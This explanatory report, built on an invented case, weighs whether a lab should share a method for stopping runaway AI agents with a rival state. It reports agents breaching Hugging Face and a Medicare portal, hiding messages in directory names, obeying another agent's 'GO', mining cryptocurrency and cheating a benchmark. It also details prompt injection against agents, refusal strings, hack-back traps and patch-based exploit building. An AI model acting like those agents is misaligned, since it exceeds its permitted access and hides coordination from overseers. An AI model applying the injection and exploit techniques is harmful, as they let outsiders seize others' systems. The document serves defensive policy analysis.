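# Sharing a Method That Stops a Dangerous AI System With a Rival State

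## The problem of stopping a dangerous AI system that a rival also runs

A stop method is any technique that halts, disables or takes over an AI system from outside. A government or company that holds one must decide who else should get it. The decision is hardest when a rival state runs the same kind of system or is being harmed by it, because the knowledge that would let the rival end an emergency may also let it interfere with the holder's own systems. Governments have long faced similar choices over software flaws and nuclear safeguards. For AI, the choice became practical in 2026, when AI systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to access.

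The following case is invented. A laboratory in one country tests AI systems that run on Heron, a model that anyone can download. A researcher there finds a paragraph of text that makes a Heron system drop its task and shut down whenever it reads the paragraph on a web page or in a file. A rival state across the border uses Heron in its ports and electricity grid. Some of those systems no longer respond to their operators and are copying themselves onto rented servers, a few of them abroad. The laboratory's paragraph would probably halt them. But the laboratory also uses Heron for customer service and part of its research, and the paragraph stops those systems too. Nobody at the laboratory knows yet whether a different paragraph built on the same pattern could make Heron do something other than stop.

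### Terms, with examples from the Hugging Face incident

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and one real incident illustrates nearly all of it. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data. The models were working as agents, which means they took actions through software tools over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those did most of the damage because they went looking for the answers elsewhere.

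OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no internet access. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. Artifactory had a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its operator did not intend. The way it renewed login tokens could give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. The agents devised an exploit for this flaw, which is a working technique or piece of code that uses a vulnerability. They devised another that made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, so that JFrog could write a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability. A flaw is called a zero-day if the maker does not yet know about it and so has not patched it. The agents found several zero-days, including one in how Hugging Face's servers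 handled HDF5 files, a format for large data sets. They used it to extract login credentials from machines in live use.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. One example is Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. Chinese developers defend the practice partly by arguing that security teams can inspect such models and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But open weights make a dangerous system harder to stop, because the developer cannot shut down every copy or make every user install a patch. The copies start out with the same weaknesses, so one laboratory's discovery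 about Heron matters in both countries.

A prompt injection, such as the Heron paragraph, is text placed where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. A real attempt came to light in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing American models on a hacking exercise with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent tried to leave malicious instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them.

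### Why an agent that halts for a stranger may obey other orders

The Heron paragraph works only because the model reads it and acts on it, whereas cutting the power to a computer does not depend on the model's response. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the web pages it visits and the messages sent to it as text, and it has no dependable way to tell who wrote which part. If it can mistake a stranger's words for an order to stop, the same weakness may lead it to mistake other words for an order to send a file or attack a server.

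In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents followed orders to wait and to attack from other agents that had no authority to give them. The agents had found a way to leave one another messages inside Artifactory by encoding them in directory names. One agent, preparing to copy data out of Hugging Face, posted a request that the others HOLD. Others waited, and their written reasoning mentioned waiting for a GO. Another agent had paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after reasoning that its task did not call for harm to real infrastructure. When a different agent posted GO through the same channel, with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent carried on and described the message in its reasoning as an "authorization".

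This evidence is suggestive but limited. The senders were fellow agents with similar tasks, not a foreign laboratory. The agents also ran without the protections that OpenAI puts around its public products. In a later test, the company found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Obedience was also inconsistent. In one post, an agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause, and some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

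OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorized instructions. This is a sensible fix, but it may make the agents harder for outsiders to stop, because an agent that ignores a stranger's GO command will probably also ignore a stranger's HOLD command.

Some methods of stopping an agent would also show people how to steer it, but an input that crashes the program would only halt it. The Heron laboratory does not yet know which kind of method it has.

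### Who could have stopped the agents of 2026

OpenAI could end the Hugging Face intrusion by stopping its own test runs, and it began stopping them on 19 July. AISI had also stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert. Neither needed a stop method in the sense used here, because each controlled the machines the models ran on.

The victims were in a worse position to stop the agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. During those four days, Hugging Face had no way to shut the agents down, and OpenAI, which did, was unaware of the need. Partial measures had already failed. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it wiped out the agents' message board without understanding its purpose, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

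In June 2026 the victim had been a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails tabled in Australia's parliament, including OpenAI's own notice. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the notice, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through a public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government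 also disclosed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The company and the government were from allied countries and had no secret to protect from each other. If they had been rivals, OpenAI would have had more reason to hesitate before sending the warning, and the government would have had more reason to doubt it.

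The Chinese record is thinner. Its fullest first-hand account concerns ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba trained to write software. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers early one morning. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but when they compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs, they found that the agent was responsible. Without being asked to do either, it had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an address outside the company. Such a tunnel is opened from inside the network, so it gets around filters on incoming traffic.

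Press accounts of this incident can be unreliable. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report that relays Reuters, dates it to March 2026 and adds that security systems detected and blocked the activity. The developers give no date, but their paper first appeared in December 2025. They also describe violations that recurred across several runs, which is less reassuring than a single blocked attempt.

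A milder case certainly dates from 2026. In August the company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, during a hacking test, had found that its sandbox still allowed connections to the code-sharing site GitHub. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes the firm as explaining that the model downloaded the test's own files and read the solution. According to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), AISI, whose test it was, blamed Frontier Security's setup, and the model attacked nobody. This looks more like cheating on a poorly secured test than a loss of control.

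Baptista and Chen (2026) reviewed more than 200 documents for the Reuters article *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* and found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME's tunnel is compatible with that finding, because it was a connection to the outside and the developers do not report that the agent itself moved. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, whom they interviewed, cautioned that incidents in China might go unreported.

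As far as anyone has disclosed, the Heron emergency has not happened, but the conditions for it are less far-fetched. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Baptista and Chen note that non-Chinese developers and operators already use agents that run on Chinese models. Training data can cross the border too, and part of ROME's came from Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. It is not known whether weaknesses spread this way, but a holder would be rash to assume that a flaw in a rival's system has no counterpart at home.

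### Four kinds of help

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival can mean different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The Heron laboratory could offer any of the following.

It could warn the rival that a danger exists and roughly where. OpenAI's email to Services Australia did this, describing the flaw in general terms and leaving the agency to confirm it. A Heron warning might be a single sentence saying that outside text can halt these agents. The warning would not stop any agents by itself, but it would give the rival's researchers a good idea of what to look for.

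A state that has found a paragraph of text that stops the agents could give its rival a patch, perhaps a filter that removes the paragraph before an agent reads it. The patch would protect the rival's agents that still obey their operators. It would not affect the runaway agents, because nobody can update them, and if it did reach them, it would remove the only known way to stop them.

The laboratory could hand over the exploit itself, which in this case is a paragraph of text. Of the four options, only this one could halt the runaway agents tonight. But the rival could then use the exploit against the laboratory by putting the paragraph on a web page that the laboratory's own agents read.

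Or it could share a general safety technique, one that makes many systems safer without depending on a flaw in any of them. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, software reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and alerts a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI found that if its current monitors had been running on those tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer in any country could adopt the idea without learning how to attack Heron. But monitoring has to be in place beforehand, and it is of little use against agents that have already left their operator's machines.

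Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that American and Chinese companies and researchers should be able to exchange safety information directly, rather than depend only on the new official channel for reporting AI incidents. The argument is strong for warnings and general techniques, because they reveal little that would help an attacker. It is much less helpful for deciding what the holder of an exploit should do with it.

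### Why a holder might help, and what it would fear

One reason to help a rival is that its accident may spread to other countries. The Medicare breach began with a routine research task at an American company and ended inside an Australian government server. If Heron agents in the rival's electricity grid are copying themselves onto servers abroad, some of those servers may be in the laboratory's own country.

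The other reason is that a single system may threaten both sides. In July, agents running on a second OpenAI model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face. In the British tests, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Agents can pick up one another's methods this way regardless of which country they run in, and if a state halts only the copies on its own territory, the remaining copies may return.

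However, sharing the method might also teach the rival how to attack. At the least, the rival could switch off the laboratory's agents whenever it chose. If the paragraph can be rewritten to give other orders, the rival could also command the agents.

A holder may also fear that the rival will take more risks once it has a remedy, an effect called risk compensation. (American officials had a related worry about permissive action links, locks that require a code before anyone can use a nuclear weapon.) No incident of 2026 tests this directly, but OpenAI did become more cautious after its accident. It paused part of its training after July, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. A rival rescued quickly and quietly might never feel the same pressure. Some in the industry already favor moving quickly. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology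 company Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they met such cases at all, though he also called for a balance between development and managing risk.

The danger of teaching the rival an attack is greatest when the holder shares the exploit and slight when it shares a general technique, so the holder can reduce this danger by choosing carefully what to send. It cannot avoid risk compensation the same way, because anything that makes the rival's agents safer, including monitoring, could also encourage the rival to deploy more of them.

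## Working out what a stop method does and what it gives away

Before the Heron laboratory can decide whom to tell, it has to find out why its paragraph works. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) divides a prompt injection into a trigger, which is the wording that gets the model to treat the text as an order, and the order itself. If the Heron paragraph consists of a trigger followed by an order to stop, the laboratory can replace that order with a different one and see whether Heron obeys. If Heron does, anyone who has the paragraph can steer the model as well as stop it.

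The substitute order can be harmless. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested models at Google DeepMind on 100 scenarios in which the injected order had nothing to do with the agent's task. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session would read an order to record somebody's blood pressure. They wanted to measure whether a model obeys strangers, rather than whether it recognises a dangerous request. A holder could copy this design to learn what it needs to know without building a weapon. It would learn less from a failed substitution than from a successful one, because other wording might still work.

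### Prompt injection against attacking agents

Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a program that defends a computer by hijacking the AI agents that attack it. Mantis runs decoy services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins, beside the real ones. When an agent breaks into a decoy, which is good evidence of bad intent, Mantis puts a prompt injection into the decoy's reply, hidden from any human who views it on a screen. The defender does not need to know which model the attacker uses. An injection worked better when it presented its instructions as the last step of the break-in than when it bluntly told the agent to ignore earlier instructions.

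The injection can lead the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system that produces new folders for as long as the agent keeps opening them, or get it to run a command that opens its own machine to the defender. The team tried both against three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as they attacked three deliberately easy practice machines. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. With it, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, and Mantis trapped the agent or gained access to its machine in about 95%. Most of Mantis's failures came when an agent made a mistake attacking the decoy, moved on to the real service and never read the injection.

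Mantis took over the attacker's machine slightly more reliably than it trapped the agent. A takeover only requires the agent to follow one instruction, whereas the tarpit has to keep it occupied. The agent also ran the command without inspecting it, so a defender could substitute almost any other. A holder that shared Mantis would therefore give the recipient a way to steer agents as well as stop them.

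Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tested a wider set of 15 techniques. Most of these plant false information where an agent will find it, rather than giving the agent an order. Examples include a log entry showing no known flaws in the machine, a long list of invented vulnerabilities, and files that refer to one another in a circle. On average, a planted item had its intended effect 55% to 68% of the time, depending on which of four models the agent used. The team then put ten items on each of 11 practice machines and sent in an agent running on GPT-4o. It got into none of them, but this slightly overstates how well the traps worked, because the agent had never got into four of the machines even without them.

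Adding explicit prompt injections to the planted items generally made them less effective, often because the model or the service running it detected the manipulation. False information was harder to guard against. When the researchers warned the agent about the traps in its standing instructions, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also treated 94% of the harmless items as traps. The defender still benefits in that case, because an agent that distrusts nearly everything it reads is a poor attacker.

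By 2026, simple injections had stopped working on the best models. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes tests from April 2026 in which a security team hid injections inside programs that Claude Opus 4.6 was taking apart. None of the injections worked, but wasting the model's effort did. One program, wrapped in 100,000 layers of encryption, used up the model's budget before the model reached the part that mattered. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares the decisions of 21 models with those of 47 human testers and also finds that deception still works on AI attackers, though not for the reasons it works on people.

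Injections still work when attackers adapt them. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 agents search for a working injection, sharing notes and building on the best attempts, with at most 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, resisted every attempt in 66% of scenarios. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in 1%. The team had switched off Google's extra protections for Gemini, so the version customers use may do better. If Heron, which is also open-weight, resembles the other three open-weight models, injections that stop it are probably easy to find, and so are injections that make it do something else.

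The same experiments suggest how much a working example helps whoever receives it. The attacking agents started either with a library of strategies that had worked before or with nothing. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library raised a weaker attacking model's success rate from 9% to 27%, but it made almost no difference to the strongest one, which succeeded about two times in three either way. When the strongest attacker started without the library but could save each success and learn from it, it succeeded in 95% of scenarios. A recipient with weak tools would therefore gain most from a ready-made collection, while one with strong tools may need only a few successes to build on.

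Patching has helped only partly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to make a model reveal a secret, across nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Such code can help protect secrets because it can search an answer for a known password, but it is harder to write a program that recognises every harmful action an agent might take.

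### Stop signals and refusal triggers

Some stop methods contain no order that a recipient could replace. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, gave a string of characters that made Claude models refuse to continue, so that developers could test whether their programs handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string could work anywhere in the text Claude was reading. As long as it stayed in the conversation's history, every later request failed.

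People soon used the string to keep Claude away. A blogger who writes as Aphyr put it on every page of a personal site and found that it worked only in certain positions on the page. Others used it as an attack. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), written from the point of view of an autonomous agent, describes how someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, its session ended. The attacker needed no special access, since anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

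Halting an agent does more damage when the agent is guarding something. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that a document containing the string could end an automated audit before any checks had run. The record of the stop might look like a normal finish. A method that can only stop agents may therefore still be unsafe to share, because a rival could use it to switch off the agents that inspect code or watch a network, and then attack by other means. The rival could also use the string to learn which of the holder's systems run on Claude, as Frichette notes, because other models would not react to it.

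Attackers have already done something similar without an official string. ESET, a security company, found that a Russia-aligned group had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine, with a request for help building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments. The comment did nothing when the script ran. It was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to keep reading before it reached the harmful code.

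Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, fed a file with a similar trick to several models. Claude stopped in every mode. Gemini stopped when used through its programming interface but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local machine read the whole file and identified the malware. Cohen attributes the difference to guardrails, which are separate safety systems that monitor what enters and leaves a model, rather than to the models' capabilities. Some of the blocked models had begun to describe the malware correctly when the guardrail cut them off.

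A refusal trigger may not stop a runaway agent, because a copy of an open-weight model on a rented server may have no guardrail in front of it. Some refusals come from the model's own training, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues triggered these in attacking agents, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train them away. If Heron's developer had trained a secret stop phrase into the weights, it might work on many of the runaway copies. It would also be a backdoor, and whoever learned the phrase could halt every other copy of Heron that read it.

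A company that runs its own model can disable a stop signal for all its customers at once. According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, which ended its use as an attack and as a defence. Anthropic now advises developers to retry refused requests on a different Claude model. That is sensible for a customer whose work has stopped for no good reason, but it means a trigger has to stop the second model as well.

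Another kind of input stops a model by breaking it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that short sequences of rare tokens, fragments of text that seldom appear in training data, made some open models, including Llama, Mistral and Falcon, produce nonsense. If the Heron paragraph works this way, the laboratory is lucky, because the paragraph contains no instruction that someone could replace with a different one.

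### Flaws in the software around the model

An agent consists of a model and the software that feeds it text, runs the commands it writes and stores the results. Any part of that software may have a vulnerability that a file, a web page or a server's reply could exploit. The effect could be a crash or complete control of the machine the agent runs on.

The counterattack in Mantis belongs partly here because, although it begins with an injection, it succeeds because the surrounding software runs whatever command the model writes. Without using an injection, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three attacking agents they tested to run untrusted code by planting a message that made the code look useful for the agent's task. ESET warns that the outside tools an agent calls, such as programs for unpacking files, give attackers further openings.

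Whoever controls the machine can stop the agent, but can also read its files, use its passwords and give it new work. In the Heron emergency, a method that gives this control might halt a runaway agent in the rival's electricity grid, but it would also let anyone who had it into the grid's computers. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and that an attacker can make it less effective by running the agent in a tightly sealed sandbox. The method would also miss copies of the agent on other machines.

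Exposure to these flaws depends on the software rather than the model. Two agents that run on different models but open files with the same program share that program's vulnerabilities, while two Heron agents with different software may not share any. Software made a difference even in the tarpit, where three agents running on the same model ran up different bills because their software fed different amounts of past output back to the model. The holder therefore needs to list its agents' software as well as its models.

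The software's maker can usually patch such a flaw, as JFrog could with the token flaw in Artifactory, but a skilled reader may be able to work out from the patch what was wrong.

### Cutting off accounts, computing power and networks

A provider can also stop an agent by revoking its login, switching off its machine or disconnecting it from the network. OpenAI did this when it ended its own test runs in July. The method depends on control of the machines, not on a secret or a weakness in the model, so sharing it gives a recipient almost nothing to use elsewhere. The holder would tell the recipient which accounts and servers the agent is using and which companies host them.

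Revoking an account fails if the agent, or whoever runs it, can get back in. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports that Anthropic accused three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those were companies, not runaway agents, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained login credentials that nobody had given them. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own servers, there is no account to revoke.

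If an AI system had already spread around the world, governments might consider much cruder measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three that a state could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

One stop method is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States produced a powerful pulse in 1962 when it set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. A pulse strong enough to disable the computers running an AI system would also hit hospitals, water pumps and the equipment needed for recovery. A rival might take the explosion for the start of a war.

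Another method is to shut down the global internet, for instance by interfering with the gateway protocols, the rules networks use to exchange traffic. The internet has so many cables and routes that this may be impossible in practice. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI system running on the machines it had already reached, and would cut off the people trying to coordinate a response.

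The last method is to release a specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises RAND's conclusion that none of the three methods is reliable, that each could do catastrophic collateral damage, and that they could provoke nuclear retaliation.

These options differ greatly in what sharing them would involve. Rival states already know how to disconnect cables, and nuclear powers know how to produce an electromagnetic pulse, so they would need only warning and consent from each other. A tool AI would be the most dangerous option to share, since a program that can find and disable one AI system could probably be used against others, including those of the state that shared it.

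### How often an input that works on one model works on another

The laboratory knows that the paragraph stops its own Heron agents, but it still has to find out whether it also stops its other models. A holder whose rival uses a completely different model has to check this for every one of its own systems.

The largest body of evidence comes from a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on the same models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked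 on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in agents that browse the web. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many attacks that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest.

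The danger to the holder of sharing a stop method depends on whose model is harder to fool. If the rival's model is easier to fool, an input found by testing it will often fail on the holder's. An input found on the holder's stronger model will probably work on the rival's too, which makes it useful in an emergency, but sharing it would give the rival a way to stop the holder's best-defended agents.

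These figures may make attacks look more portable than they are, because contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another. Models have also improved since the contest. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Even during the contest, attacks sometimes failed when repeated on the same model they had originally beaten, so a holder should test its stop method many times before promising a rival that it will work.

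The pattern behind an attack may work on other models even if its exact wording does not. One template from the contest told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model that developers trained against one leading model and then used successfully against others. A program that finds stop paragraphs is therefore much riskier to share than a single paragraph.

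Nearly all of this evidence concerns attempts to make a model do something. Inputs that only halt a model may transfer less predictably to other models, since the trigger in Cohen's test depended on each product's guardrails. The holder can find out whether such an input works on its own systems by testing them. Dziemian and colleagues did a similar check before publishing, and released only 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which had failed on every closed model they tested.

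### The methods compared

The ratings below are judgments from this evidence, and a holder's own tests should override them.

| Stop method | Does it only stop, or also steer? | Does it work on other systems? | Can a patch remove the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Usually steers, because a recipient can replace the order | Often on weaker models, rarely on stronger ones | Partly: training helps, but adaptive attacks still succeed |
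| False information and tarpits | Mostly delays or diverts, but some versions make the agent run code | Probably: the planted items worked on all four models tested | With difficulty: a more suspicious agent also rejects useful information |
| Built-in stop string | Only stops, though it can silence an agent on guard | Only on models designed to respond to it | Yes on a company's own service, but not on every copy of an open-weight model |
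| Refusal trigger | Only stops, with the same danger to guards | On some products, depending on their guardrails | Partly, by adjusting the guardrail or retrying on another model |
| Rare tokens that break the model | Only stops | On certain open models | A filter can block known examples, but not on runaway copies |
| Flaw in the surrounding software | A crash only stops, but control of the machine also steers | On any agent with the same software, whatever its model | Usually, once the maker knows |
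| Cutting off accounts or computing power | Only stops | Only where the provider controls access | There is no flaw to patch, but a user may return through another account |
| Internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulse | Only stops, along with much else | Yes, indiscriminately | There is no flaw to patch, though backup routes and shielding reduce the effect |
| Tool AI | Probably both | Probably, if its operator can choose new targets | Only the particular flaws it uses |

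## Estimating what the rival would learn, and whether it would get there alone

A rival might soon have found a stop method without help, so what a laboratory gives away by sharing one depends on how long that would have taken. If the Heron laboratory sends its paragraph on Monday and the rival's researchers would have found an equally good method by Friday, the laboratory has saved them four days, but it has given away far more if they would never have found one.

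A rival can find a method independently, receive it from the holder, work it out from a patch, or record and study an attack that uses it.

### Learning from what the holder hands over

Anyone who reads the Heron paragraph can copy it, so handing it over gives the rival a working exploit at once. A rival given only a description of a software flaw would still have to build the exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 207 exploits belonging to a private team of vulnerability researchers, given the cover name BUSBY. Once the team had a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, about a tenth took more than 90 days, and one took 955 days.

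People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than exploiting it. A warning that explains the flaw precisely could therefore save the rival most of the work, even if it contains no code. These figures describe specialists working between 2002 and 2016, often on software they already knew well. A less experienced team would probably have been slower, and a team with today's AI agents may be faster.

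### Learning from a patch

A patch shows an attacker where a flaw was, because the maker had to change the program there. Makers usually send out patches as compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. The attacker therefore keeps a copy of the old version and runs both versions through a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like readable code. Other software then matches the corresponding parts of the two versions and picks out those that differ.

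Many of these differences are unrelated to security, so the attacker looks for one that makes the program stricter, such as a new check on input length, and writes an input that would fail the check. If this input crashes the old version but not the new one, the attacker has found the flaw. The last step, often the hardest, is to turn the crash into control of the machine.

A small change can reveal a lot. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD copied a sender's credentials into a 128-byte space without checking that they would fit. The obvious repair is to add that check, and anyone who notices the new check knows to send credentials that are too long.

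*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) presented software that automated part of this work. Given a program and its patched version, the software generated exploits for five Microsoft programs. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from the security firm Errata Security, called the result overstated because the "exploits" were not working attacks and the software automated only one of many steps. The objection was fair, but AI agents can now sometimes carry out the remaining steps.

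*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. Each agent received the old and patched programs in compiled form, with no source code and no description of the flaw. It had to find an input that triggered the flaw only in the old version. In a separate test, it had to break into a running copy of the old program and retrieve a secret.

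| Agent and model | Found the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

To isolate the patch's effect, the researchers had Codex attempt 20 of the tasks with and without access to the patched program. It produced exploits for five with the patch and two without. Sometimes the agent found the flaw directly from the patch. At other times, it saw from the patch that its first idea was poor and then exploited a different flaw in the old version.

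The test was easier than a real attack in at least one way. When the researchers switched on the standard protections that makers can build into programs, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had beaten before. They had also arranged for the main tests to run without the models' usual safeguards, which a rival using a commercial service might have to get around.

Some attackers do not need to decompile anything, because open-source projects publish their repairs as readable code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that builds demonstration exploits from those repairs alone. Public notices also help attackers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known but unpatched flaws.

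These success rates don't show how long the work takes. Wijayadi and colleagues limited each attempt by calls to the model, about 1,000, rather than by time, and they note that people doing this work by hand often needed days or weeks. A holder can get a more useful figure by giving its own patch to the best agents available and timing them before sending the patch to anyone.

Brumley and colleagues warned that when a maker releases a patch in stages, the first recipients can attack everyone still waiting. A rival state could do the same if it received a patch before the holder had updated its own systems. Updating can be slow. Wijayadi and colleagues cite a study of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, which found that 3% of the secure websites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months after the flaw was disclosed.

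A filter for the Heron paragraph would be especially easy to learn from, because it has to contain the paragraph or a description of what to look for. If Heron's developer retrained the model instead, nobody could tell what had been repaired by reading the new weights. But the rival could feed many texts to the old and new models and look for a text that stopped only the old model.

### Learning from an attack

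The best-documented cases of learning from use involve the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers believe is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of the team's tools, including an exploit called EternalBlue. But a group known as Buckeye, which *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) describes as Chinese, already had some of the team's methods. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that on 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that keeps hidden access to a computer.

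Buckeye also improved what it had. It delivered DoublePulsar with a tool that combined a flaw the Equation Group also exploited with a zero-day of Buckeye's own, and within six months it had extended the tool to more versions of Windows. Symantec established all this from the programs and the dates of the attacks, but it only infers how Buckeye obtained the Equation Group's methods. It suggests Buckeye may have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack, and finds less support for the idea that Buckeye broke into one of the group's servers or that an insider leaked them.

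The evidence of copying is stronger for Jian, an exploit that another Chinese group, APT31, had used since at least 2015. Itkin and Cohen of the security company Check Point compared it with EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that existed by 2013. Both contain the same window name, the same print job number and the same two-character string, which speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean agreed was meaningless. The exploit would still work if these details were changed, so two teams are unlikely to have chosen them independently.

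Jian also contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to write that code, because EpMe shared a component with an exploit that did work on Windows 2000, but APT31 had no apparent reason to. A debugging message in Jian also mislabels the flaw as an overflow. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 copied EpMe's files without fully understanding them.

They do not know how APT31 got the files. It may have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, or on another network it was watching. It may also have broken into the Equation Group's own servers, in which case Jian is an example of theft rather than of learning from an attack. The American defence company Lockheed Martin reported Jian to Microsoft, which suggests, but does not prove, that APT31 had used it against an American target.

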